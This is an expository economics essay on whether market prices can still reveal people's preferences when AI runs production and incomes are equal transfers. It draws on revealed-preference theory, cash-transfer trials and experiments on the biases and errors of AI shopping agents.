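# Can Prices Still Reveal Human Preferences When AI Runs Production and Incomes Are Transfers?

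## The question: what producers must learn, and from whom

In a market economy, what people buy largely determines what firms make. When people want more bicycles than shops have in stock, the price tends to rise, bicycles become more profitable to build, and firms build more of them. Economists call this arrangement a price system. It rations existing goods and gives producers evidence about what to make next, without anyone having to ask buyers what they want.

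Most households get the money they spend in this way mainly by working. Suppose instead that AI systems make nearly everything and that people live on equal payments. Output would still have to match what people want, but people would have almost no part in production, and their spending would be one of the few ways producers could learn what they want. Would prices still be good evidence of those wants? Or would a planning authority with enough data and computing power do better without prices? In the twentieth century, when planners had clerks rather than AI, the economists Ludwig von Mises, Oskar Lange and Friedrich Hayek debated an earlier version of the second question.

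### The imagined economy

The hypothetical economy has AI-run production, meaning that AI systems decide what to make and how, and do nearly all the work. Wages are negligible. Every person receives a flat transfer, an equal periodic payment that does not depend on work and can be spent freely.

We are still far from this. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track, though, to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half of that income.

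Economic theory gives some reason to take the case seriously. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) points out that in all the standard models of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough. This is because once machines can do everything people can, and outnumber them, the owners of the machines collect most of the income.

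The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which wages become negligible only relative to total income. Computers in this economy can do any job with a finite amount of computing power, so no employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. This caps wages, and because computing power keeps growing while the cap stays fixed, labour's share of income shrinks. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁸ for everyone alive, while the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Yet wages stay positive, and on average they end up higher than before the machines arrived.

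So a person in such an economy could still earn a decent wage by today's standards. Whether that wage matters depends on how much of the income from machines is transferred to people. If the transfer is small, anyone with a saleable skill will outspend their neighbours, and incomes will not be equal. The imagined economy's assumption that the transfer is large enough to make these differences negligible is as much political as technical.

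Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how a government might pay for it. They describe a "post-labor economy" in which AI has displaced most work but humans are still the main consumers, and in which taxes, chiefly on consumption, fund a uniform lump sum for everyone. Each household in their model can spend and save no more than its after-tax wages, its wealth and the return on it, and the transfer. Take away the wages and the wealth, ignore saving, and only the transfer is left. If T is the transfer, and a person buys the quantities x₁, x₂ and so on at the prices p₁, p₂ and so on (with any tax included in the price), then

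p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ T

This is the person's budget constraint, the limit on what they can buy with a given sum at given prices. T is the same for everyone. Removing wealth is the most doubtful of these steps, since somebody owns the machines and may have far more than T to spend.

### Prices, budgets and trade-offs

A price is the amount of money a buyer must pay for one unit of a good. Whether a swim for 10 is cheap or expensive depends on what else 10 would buy. So buyers choose based on the relative price, which is how much of one good they must give up to get a unit of another.

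Suppose Ana receives a transfer of 1,000 a month. A swim costs 10 and an evening at the theatre costs 40, so the relative price of the theatre is four swims. Near the end of the month, Ana has 40 left and spends it on the theatre. She could have had four swims instead, which is evidence that she prefers the evening at the theatre. A month later, the theatre costs 60, and Ana spends her last 60 on six swims. If her tastes and the rest of her spending have not changed, an evening at the theatre is worth between four and six swims to her. Each further change of price would narrow the range.

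A purchase shows a trade-off only when the buyer would buy more if she could, which is what economists mean by a binding budget constraint. If swims and plays were both free, or if Ana's transfer were so large that she never came near spending it all, she would do each until she had had enough. An observer would learn that she likes both, but not which she would sooner give up. A binding budget also gives her a reason to choose with some care, because a dull evening at the theatre means four fewer swims, whereas she gives up nothing by answering a questionnaire.

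Budgets would still limit what people can buy even if machines did all the production, as long as people want things that machines cannot make more of, such as land in the middle of a city.

### Three things a producer might want to know

The first is what people prefer. In economics, a preference is a person's ranking of the options open to them. Ana, for example, would rather have one evening at the theatre than one swim. A ballot or survey can collect these rankings, and sometimes they are enough. If two swimming pool designs cost the same to build, the builder only needs to know which one swimmers like better.

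Options usually take different amounts of resources to provide, so the producer needs to know how much of one people would give up for another. Suppose the land, energy and machine time used for one theatre seat for one evening could provide three swims instead. Ana would give up at least four swims for the seat, but not ten, so she would benefit if some resources moved from pools to theatres. If the seat took the resources of ten swims, the same move would leave her worse off. She ranks one evening at the theatre above one swim in both cases, so her ranking doesn't show whether the move would benefit her. Her choices at different prices can show this, which is the main advantage of a price system over a vote.

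Neither kind of knowledge includes a person's considered values, meaning what they would endorse on reflection. Someone may bet on their phone every night and regret it every morning, while the sales figures accurately show strong demand for betting. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats this as a persistent weakness of even well-run markets, because a market with no trading costs may still "optimise manipulated preferences". It proposes letting prices allocate whatever remains scarce and judging the results by separate "flourishing accounts", which would cover matters like distribution, public goods and the integrity of people's preferences. The worry seems right, but the remedy mostly shifts the difficulty, because somebody must then decide which preferences count as manipulated, and purchases cannot settle that. Planning has the same problem, since a planner that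 relies on the same purchases will build the same betting apps unless it has another source of knowledge and permission to overrule what people buy.

### Income as a means of expression

Kenta Ikeuchi's *Economics in the Age of AI* (2026), a column published in June by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, argues that a transfer could keep prices informative. Ikeuchi imagines a "fully automated society" in which AI and robots produce all necessary goods and services and take over much of the work of government. Economics would still study how to allocate whatever stays scarce. Prices would still carry information about which resources are scarce, how much people demand them and what limits their supply. But prices can reflect people's demands only if people have money, and in this society nobody earns a living by working. Ikeuchi therefore sees universal basic income as both relief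 for the unemployed and the purchasing power with which people express their preferences.

A month later David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, made a similar point in terms of voting. People "vote" on what the economy should produce by buying what they want. The rich have more votes than the poor, so market prices would seem to reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. McAllester offers this as a plausible assumption, without establishing it, and then sets questions of fairness aside.

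Purchases can reveal more than votes, because a ballot records only which side a voter is on. A person with a fixed budget who spends heavily on one thing has less for everything else, and so shows how strongly they want it. But equal incomes do not give people truly equal votes, because people in different states of health have needs of different weight, as McAllester notes. Someone who must spend half the transfer on medicine has only the other half with which to influence the supply of everything else, and that spending on medicine reflects illness more than taste.

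Ikeuchi also raises two possibilities that would change what prices reveal. The first is that basic income might come partly in kind, as energy quotas or as rights to basic healthcare and education. There are good reasons for such guarantees, but each one reduces the range of trade-offs people make. If everyone receives a fixed quota of energy and nobody may sell it, no one finds out what people would give up for a little more. The second is that AI agents, which can process far more information than a human shopper, might come to use signals with many dimensions (quality, delivery time, environmental impact) instead of a price, which has only one. These signals would describe goods in more detail, but would not by themselves reveal the trade-offs people would make, such as how much delay they would accept for better quality.

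Ikeuchi's sequel, *Will the World Cup continue in a fully automated society?* (2026), goes further and suggests that AI might manage people's desires and allocate resources more effectively than markets can. The column does not explain how, and is mainly about festivals, shared meals and other activities in which people are participants and not just customers. But if the suggestion is correct, there is no need to keep prices for what they reveal about preferences.

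### Three arrangements

Producers could learn what people want in at least three ways, which differ in who decides on output and in what evidence they use.

- Competing producers: rival AI-run firms decide output by what consumers buy. One firm's pool is full every night, so it raises the price of a swim, and a rival sees the profit and opens a second pool nearby.
- A price-guided planner: a single authority decides output, but people spend their transfers freely and the authority reads the resulting demand. It runs every pool and theatre, sets ticket prices at which the places just fill, and shifts resources towards whatever people will pay most for relative to its cost.
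- A planner without consumer markets: a single authority infers wants from data and from what people say, and assigns goods directly. It concludes from Ana's health records and her conversations with it that she would enjoy two swims a week, and books them for her.

The first two are closer to each other than the old debate between market and plan would suggest. McAllester's paper restates a result that goes back to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. It treats the economy as a list of production processes, each of which turns some goods into others at a given rate. The aim is to maximize the total output of consumer goods, each weighted by its market price. Goods that only factories buy, such as engines, have no consumer price, but the calculation can give them a shadow price, which is the value to the whole plan of one more unit of a scarce input. The theorem is that no small change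 in production would improve the total if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. In this model, a planner who has found the best plan and firms that have competed away their profits would meet the same condition.

If everyone receives a flat transfer and spends all of it, the theorem's price-weighted total always equals the sum of the transfers, whatever the factories produce. McAllester's condition still works because it uses fixed prices to test whether a small change in output would be worth more to buyers. But prices change with output, so someone must keep measuring them. The model is also static and linear, and it doesn't explain how to find the best plan.

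The theorem highlights that consumer prices come from people's choices to buy or not buy what is on offer, not from the calculation. Competing firms and the price-guided planner need these prices equally, though the two arrangements can differ in how quickly producers respond and in what producers have reason to do with the information. A planner without consumer markets has no such prices and must find a substitute good enough to distinguish four swims from six.

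Where consumers do spend, their wants reach producers through purchases and prices. Suppose Ana would like to swim more often. Her want becomes a purchase when she gives up something else to pay for a swim, or when an AI shopping agent, a system that searches and buys on her behalf, does so for her. Her purchase and thousands of others, set against a limited number of places in the pool, move the price. The price, compared with the cost of providing another swim, gives producers a reason to change output. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that shopping agents' mistakes could pull prices away from what people want.

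## What one person's purchases reveal when the income is a transfer

Ana's wants can affect a price only if they show up in what she buys. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to infer people's wants from their purchases without asking them, which economists call revealed preference. If Ana buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she ranks the first at least as high as the second. Her ranking doesn't necessarily measure her welfare, because people also choose out of duty, as the economist Amartya Sen later objected.

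One purchase proves little about Ana's preferences, because some ranking of the goods would explain any choice she made. If she buys again at different prices, her choices can contradict each other, so we can test whether a single ranking explains both.

### Two shoppers with 12 to spend

Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a transfer of 12 a month and can buy only bread and fruit. In January a loaf costs 1 and a bag of fruit costs 2. In February the prices swap. In January Ana buys 8 loaves and 2 bags, written (8, 2), and in February she buys (2, 8). Ben buys (2, 5) in January and (5, 2) in February. Both spend the whole 12 each month.

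| Basket (loaves, bags) | Cost in January | Cost in February |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's January basket (8, 2) | 12 | 18 |
| Ana's February basket (2, 8) | 18 | 12 |
| Ben's January basket (2, 5) | 12 | 9 |
| Ben's February basket (5, 2) | 9 | 12 |

In January Ben paid 12 for (2, 5) when (5, 2) cost 9, so he could have bought (5, 2) and spent the remaining 3 on more food. In February he did the reverse, buying (5, 2) when he could have bought (2, 5) and had money left for more food. If he always prefers more food to less, no fixed ranking can explain both purchases.

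Ana is consistent, but only because she never had to choose between her two baskets. Each would have cost 18 in the month when she bought the other, so an observer can't tell which she prefers. If bread and fruit both cost 1.2 in March, each basket would cost exactly 12. Buying one would then show that she likes it at least as well as the other.

Let pₜ be the prices in month t and xₜ the basket the shopper buys that month, so that pₜ·xₛ is what month s's basket would have cost in month t. The shopper reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and a strict preference if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ. The general rule is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids cycles. A cycle is a sequence of baskets in which the shopper reveals a preference for each over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first. Checking baskets two at a time can miss longer cycles,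 such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who follows a fixed ranking, and always prefers more to less, will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function (a rule that gives each basket a score) on which every purchase scores at least as high as anything else the shopper could have afforded. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey of the field, show that both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that

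uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of months s and t.

Here uₜ is the score of month t's basket, and λₜ is roughly how much one more unit of money would have added to the score that month. So a basket that cost 3 less than the shopper's choice must score at least 3λₜ lower. Otherwise, the shopper would have done better to buy the cheaper basket and spend the 3 left over.

For Ben, the inequalities are u_Feb ≤ u_Jan − 3λ_Jan and u_Jan ≤ u_Feb − 3λ_Feb. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_Jan + λ_Feb), which is impossible when both λs are positive. For Ana, the other basket cost 6 more each time, so the inequalities are u_Feb ≤ u_Jan + 6λ_Jan and u_Jan ≤ u_Feb + 6λ_Feb. Setting both scores to 12 and both λs to 1 satisfies them.

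The proof turns these numbers into a utility function. For Ana, with b loaves and f bags of fruit, it comes out as

U(b, f) = the smaller of b + 2f and 2b + f,

which is the cost of the basket in whichever month it was cheaper. Nothing she could afford in either month scores above 12, and both baskets she bought score exactly 12. But the inequalities would also hold if the February basket scored 15 and the January one 12, or the other way round. Passing the test shows that some ranking fits the purchases, and usually many do.

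### What the theorem requires of the income

Afriat's theorem uses only data on prices and baskets. The budget is the sum spent, pₜ·xₜ, whether the shopper earned it, inherited it or received it from the state. So the logic of revealed preference still holds when a flat transfer replaces wages.

The budget must still bind, as it had to for Ana's swims and plays. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that unless we assume people want more, every possible set of purchases passes the test, because the shopper could be indifferent between all baskets. The theorem therefore assumes that every basket has a slightly better one close to it.

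Relative prices must also change. If the transfer doubles while prices stay the same, Ben can afford everything he could before and more, but no purchase from the smaller budget can contradict one from the larger. The same holds if all prices rise by a tenth. If only bread becomes more expensive and the transfer stays at 12, his options shrink and a contradiction is almost impossible. A government could make purchases more informative by raising the transfer just enough to keep last month's basket affordable at the new prices. Anyone who then switched to a different basket would reveal a preference for it over the old one. If everyone received the same payment, this would work exactly only for people who buy an average basket.

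### Measuring inconsistency

Few people pass GARP perfectly, so economists need a measure of how badly a person fails. Afriat proposed one in 1973, and Polisson and Quah set it out in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). For a number e between 0 and 1, the purchase of xₜ in month t counts as evidence of a preference over xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and of a strict preference only if the inequality is strict. With a lower e, the rejected basket xₛ must have been cheaper for the comparison to count. The efficiency index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains.

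In both months Ben spent 12 and rejected a basket that cost 9. Each choice counts as a strict preference only if 9 < 12e, which means e > 0.75. Above 0.75 his two strict preferences contradict each other, and at 0.75 neither is strict, so his index is 0.75. If the February purchase shows what he really likes, then in January he could have bought something better for 9 and saved a quarter of his budget.

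The index misses some contradictions. Suppose Ben had bought (4, 4) in February. That basket costs 12 in both months, so in January he chose (2, 5) over an equally expensive basket, and in February he chose (4, 4) when (2, 5) cost only 9. These choices violate GARP, but any e below 1 removes the January comparison, so his index is still 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that this can happen when two baskets cost exactly the same.

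A low index can mean that someone chose badly or that their tastes changed. If Ben bought fruit by mistake in January, his purchases that month overstated how much he wanted it, but if he came to like fruit less in February, his purchases reflected his tastes in both months. A producer deciding how many orchards to plant would like to know which happened, and the index can't distinguish the two. If an AI agent does Ben's shopping, the index measures the agent's consistency as much as Ben's.

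### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large online version of this test. They recruited 1,182 adults from a representative panel of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands and gave each person 25 budgets. For each budget, participants divided points between two accounts at a new exchange rate. They knew that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. At the end, a computer selected one of the 25 budgets, and participants received a quarter of a euro for each point they had put in the winning account.

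The average efficiency index was 0.881, so a typical participant wasted up to 12 percent of the budget. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 budgets, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954. The researchers in these experiments gave people their budgets without requiring work, much as a government would give a transfer, and most people still chose fairly consistently.

Choi and colleagues found that older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower for consistency than younger ones, and people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. In today's markets, people who choose more consistently therefore tend to have more money to spend. Equal transfers would remove that advantage and might make total spending a slightly noisier guide to what people want, though the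 differences in scores between groups are only a few percentage points.

People can also choose consistently and still choose badly. A participant who always put every point into the same account would score a perfect 1, even though that account often gave fewer points for the same chance of winning. To detect this, the researchers added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money. With the copies included, the average index fell to 0.733.

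*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a harder experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets, two of them with unknown odds. Only 20 people (13 percent) were perfectly consistent, but more than two thirds scored above 0.9 even on a stricter version of the index. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) examined choices with known odds. It found that the vast majority of people failed mainly to rank options consistently or to prefer more to less, and much less to follow the finer rules of the standard theory of choice under risk. This weakens inferences from purchases, because revealed preference relies on those basic properties.

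A monthly transfer also leaves some people with little money by the last week of the month. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, surveyed 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning them to answer shortly before or shortly after payday. The two groups did not differ significantly in how consistent their choices were. This suggests that people choose about as consistently in the last week of the month, but it is little evidence about the effects of lasting poverty.

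### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Evidence from real shopping is harder to interpret. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) used a year of barcode records from 1,664 Danish households and found an average efficiency of 0.51. Taken literally, that score means the households wasted about half their day-to-day budgets. Two earlier studies of grocery data had found scores of 0.97 and 0.99.

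Crawford and Pless think the gap arises mostly because they compared purchases day by day, with about 129 shopping days per household, while the earlier studies used about two dozen monthly totals. More observations give people more chances to contradict themselves. The earlier studies also covered fewer kinds of food and grouped similar products together.

The daily figure probably overstates the waste. Suppose a household runs out of coffee on Monday and buys some for 5, when rice costs 2. On Tuesday it runs out of rice and buys some for 4, when coffee is on offer at 3. These purchases violate GARP even though the household has wasted nothing. A household also buys only a few of the products in its records on any given day, so about 98 percent of the prices were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from each product's other prices. They reply that an artefact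 of daily data would not be related to people's feelings, yet households that reported more stress or more worry about money scored higher. The link is real but weak, and it suggests that people whose transfer leaves them comfortable might compare prices a little less carefully.

Laboratory scores also don't show who shops consistently. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) invited 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 investment choices, and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Consistency scores for the investment choices and the purchases were uncorrelated. The high monthly scores are somewhat reassuring for producers who plan by the month, but the experiments are a poor guide to whose purchases to trust.

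### Whether people spend a transfer like a wage

People sometimes spend a dollar differently depending on where it came from, although in the theory the source makes no difference. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro 2018) studies the US food benefit SNAP, which recipients can spend only on groceries. This restriction should not affect what most of them buy. A household with $1,000 in cash and $200 in benefits that wants $350 of groceries pays $150 of the bill in cash and has $850 left. With $1,200 in cash and no benefits, it would buy the same groceries and still have $850 left.

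Hastings and Shapiro followed nearly half a million regular customers of a US grocery chain from 2006 to 2012 to see how purchases changed when households joined or left the food stamp programme and when Congress changed the benefits. Each extra dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents. An extra dollar of cash, which they estimated from swings in petrol prices, raised it by at most 10 cents. The gap held even for households whose food spending already exceeded their benefits. Recipients also used fewer coupons and bought fewer store brands, but only for food the benefits covered.

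Hastings and Shapiro favour an explanation based on mental accounting, in which people treat money differently depending on its source. Earlier estimates were mixed, and a study of the programme's original rollout could not rule out that people treated the benefit like cash. Later evidence fits the larger effect. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises research on emergency benefits during the pandemic, when recipients again spent about half of each extra dollar, mostly on food at home.

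The name of a payment might therefore affect what people buy. If a government called its transfer a "food and housing dividend", people might buy more food and housing than they would with wages, and producers would mistake the label's effect for a preference. But mental accounting need not make anyone's choices inconsistent. Choi and colleagues note that an unobserved influence on choice leads to violations of GARP only if it varies. In the imagined economy, all of a person's money arrives under one label, so their purchases could pass every consistency test even if the label had changed how they rank goods.

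Trials of unrestricted cash come closer to a flat transfer. From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profits working with OpenResearch paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly selected people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment raised measured spending by about $310 a month. Spending rose in nearly every category, and food, rent and transport made up over half of the increase. Gifts and loans to family or charity rose the most in percentage terms, by a quarter.

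This looks like ordinary demand from people who have become less poor, with no sign that they spent the money frivolously. But almost half of the transfer is unaccounted for. Bartik and colleagues think most of it was spending that the surveys missed. In another trial, in Compton, California, spending fell. The Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports signs that households there used the money to pay off debts. Neither trial gave a comparison group the same sum in higher wages, so they cannot show directly whether people spend transfers and wages alike. The payments were also temporary, and most participants could still work.

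### What disappears with wages

A labour market reveals preferences too, because it puts a price on free time. Suppose Ana has H hours in all, keeps ℓ of them for herself and works the rest at a wage of w. She can spend w(H − ℓ) + T, so her budget constraint is

p·x + wℓ ≤ wH + T.

Free time is one more good here, and its price is the wage. If she turns down an extra hour of work at 15, she reveals that the hour is worth at least 15 to her. Pay differences also reveal preferences between kinds of work. If a warehouse pays 15 an hour for day shifts and 18 for nights, a worker who could do either and stays on days reveals that avoiding nights is worth at least 3 an hour. If the wage w is zero, the constraint becomes p·x ≤ T, and free time, effort, danger and boredom at work no longer have prices. Wages stay positive in Restrepo's model, so some of this evidence would survive, but only from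 the few people for whom the wage still mattered.

The OpenResearch trial shows the trade-off between income and free time while people still earn wages. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients of the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and mostly used the time for leisure. Their income apart from the transfer also fell by about $1,800 a year relative to that group. Bartik and colleagues estimate that, by earning less, recipients in effect used about 22 cents of each transferred dollar to buy leisure. Without wages to give up, they could not have shown that they preferred free time to what those 22 cents would have bought.

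The trial provides less evidence about which kinds of work people prefer. Recipients could have used the money to hold out for safer or more pleasant jobs, but Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement. Recipients may not have cared enough to switch, or employers may not have offered the choice. Many jobs also have fixed hours, so pay and hours were always a rougher guide to preferences than the warehouse example suggests.

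Much of the information lost would be information that producers no longer need. If machines work the night shift, nobody has to know what would persuade Ana to work it. Producers would still need to know what her time is worth to her when, for example, they decide whether to build a faster railway. Some of her purchases would show this. If she pays 5 more for a train that arrives an hour earlier, the hour is worth at least 5 to her. It would be harder to learn which kinds of work people want to keep for themselves. Today, a woman who likes teaching can show it by taking a school job that pays less than an office job. In the imagined economy she might volunteer, which would show that she would rather teach than do anything else with her morning, but not how much bread or fruit she would give up to do it.

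## When AI systems advise, buy and set prices

So far, Ana has done her own shopping, made up her own mind and paid the same price as everyone else. But an AI shopping agent might buy the swim for her, a chatbot might talk her into it, and an algorithm might set a price just for her. The sales figures would still record a swim, but they might no longer show what she would give up for one.

### Agents that make mistakes

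Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an agent to writing a contract. Ana can't list in advance what she would choose in every situation, so the agent has to guess, and sometimes it guesses wrong. She can then end up with a worse basket than she would have picked herself at the same prices. If many agents make mistakes, prices can also reflect people's preferences less accurately, which would affect even people who do their own shopping.

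Hadfield and Koh argue that prices do not drift in this way under two conditions. The market must be so large that no single buyer has much effect on the price, and the agents' mistakes must average zero and be independent of each other.

Suppose 10,000 people each receive 12 a month and would choose to spend 6 on bread and 6 on fruit. The shops have 60,000 loaves and 60,000 bags of fruit, so both sell for 1. Now suppose everyone has an AI agent do the shopping. In one case, each agent independently picks bread or fruit at random, with equal probability, and spends 3 too much on it. In another, every agent spends 1.5 too much on fruit.

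| | Total spent on fruit | Price of fruit | Price of bread | Each person's basket (loaves, bags) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 60,000 | 1 | 1 | (6, 6) |
| Independent mistakes | about 60,000 | about 1 | about 1 | (9, 3) or (3, 9) |
| Shared mistake | 75,000 | 1.25 | 0.75 | (6, 6) |

If the mistakes are independent, nobody gets the basket they wanted, but the mistakes nearly cancel in the total. Spending on fruit would usually fall within 600 of 60,000, so the price would be right to within 1 percent.

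With the shared mistake, everyone still gets six of each, because the shops have nothing else to sell. But a bag of fruit now costs 1.67 loaves instead of one. If a bag takes the same resources to produce as a loaf, producers will switch from bread to fruit until a bag costs one loaf again. Everyone then gets 7.5 bags and 4.5 loaves, even though nobody wanted that mix.

The size of the market matters too. In a village of four people, all four coins land on fruit one time in sixteen, and the price of fruit jumps to 1.5. But more buyers help much less if their mistakes are related. If the mistakes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents cancel each other's mistakes only as well as

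N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents would. At ρ = 0.01, which sounds negligible, the 10,000 agents are equivalent to about 100 independent ones, and the typical error in the price of fruit rises from 0.5 percent to 5 percent. Adding another million agents would barely help, because the formula never gives more than 1/ρ.

### What agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let three AI models buy from it. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each one affected the models' choices.

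All three models bought less of a product when its price rose, by about as much as human shoppers do for a single brand. But they also responded strongly to things that had nothing to do with the product. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The shop's "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model.

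The models also favoured different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two chose it about 25 percent of the time. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, market shares shifted substantially and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A watchmaker who lost sales because of the update could not have told from the sales figures that buyers' preferences were unchanged.

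These agents, however, were told to choose something that would suit a typical person, and had no particular person's wants to follow. The results therefore show how a model chooses when its user leaves the details open, as people often will.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with people by giving 17 models and 30 human participants choices between pairs of products. A higher rating made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, but made most of the models 30 to 80 points more likely to do so. The size of a difference mattered surprisingly little to the models. Even when one product cost twice as much as the other, they were only modestly more likely to choose the cheaper one. Describing the user's tastes changed their choices sharply. Agents told that the user had a tight budget chose the cheaper product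 and largely ignored the ratings. An agent like this might correctly report that Ana prefers the theatre to swimming, but its purchases would not reveal that an evening at the theatre is worth between four and six swims to her.

Sellers can exploit such habits cheaply. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a single sentence in a listing is worth. They showed a model two closely matched products, added the sentence to one of them and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. These are the price premiums they found for headphones:

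| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0 or less | 0 |
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the rival's listing: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0 |

The sentences about sales and experts might be useful information, since a product that 10,000 people have bought may well be better. But in the last row both listings give the same fact, and GPT-4o still accepted a 22 percent higher price for the more cheerful wording. If GPT-4o did the shopping for a whole town, one such sentence could move a price much as the shared mistake moved the price of fruit. Sellers can also use AI to write descriptions that sell better. When Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's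 description, the product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average.

Agents make mistakes even when they know exactly what their users want. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which each customer's agent knew which dishes and amenities to look for and what the dishes usually cost. Other agents represented the restaurants. When the search tool returned the three best matches, the best models came close to the maximum possible gain for customers. But the agents accepted the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time. A restaurant that cuts its prices gains little from customers whose agents do this unless it also replies first. Longer lists also led to worse choices. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

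Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. The company gave each employee $100, and Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his tastes well but missed that a second snowboard was worth much less to him.

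In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more than the weaker one and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. If agents differed like this in the imagined economy, equal transfers would not buy equal amounts, and the people who lost out might not notice.

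### Whether agents share their mistakes

A government could give everyone the same excellent agent, but then everyone would share its mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82.

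Some of that correlation would also appear among human forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Correlated forecasts also don't necessarily imply correlated purchases, but *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' purchases are more alike than people's.

Agents need not all behave alike, however. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used car, all with the goal of getting the best price. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves, and the wording of the instructions explained about 63 percent of the variation. Some people were consistently better at instructing an agent, so the agents' mistakes were not random. By contrast, Anthropic found that in its own market the choice of model mattered, while telling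 an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer models make fewer simple errors. Shared habits could outlast those errors, because they come from many people relying on the same few models. These habits will probably matter most where people leave the choice to their agents. Ana is likely to tell her agent that she wants swimming goggles, but not which brand. I therefore expect agents to distort demand for particular brands more than the relative price of swims and theatre tickets.

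Other traders might correct a biased price. A wholesaler who hears that unwanted fruit is rotting in people's kitchens could bet that the fruit's price will fall. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI traders can pool scattered information through trading. Three traders each held part of the answer to a yes-or-no question and traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes. In the two easier versions, the typical market price was close to 1 when the answer was yes and close to 0 when it was no. In the hardest, where traders had to reason about what the others knew about each other's knowledge, the price was no better than a coin toss. In April 2026, stronger models did better on all but the hardest version. People have a similar limit, so AI traders might correct prices about as well as human traders do.

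### Wants that producers create

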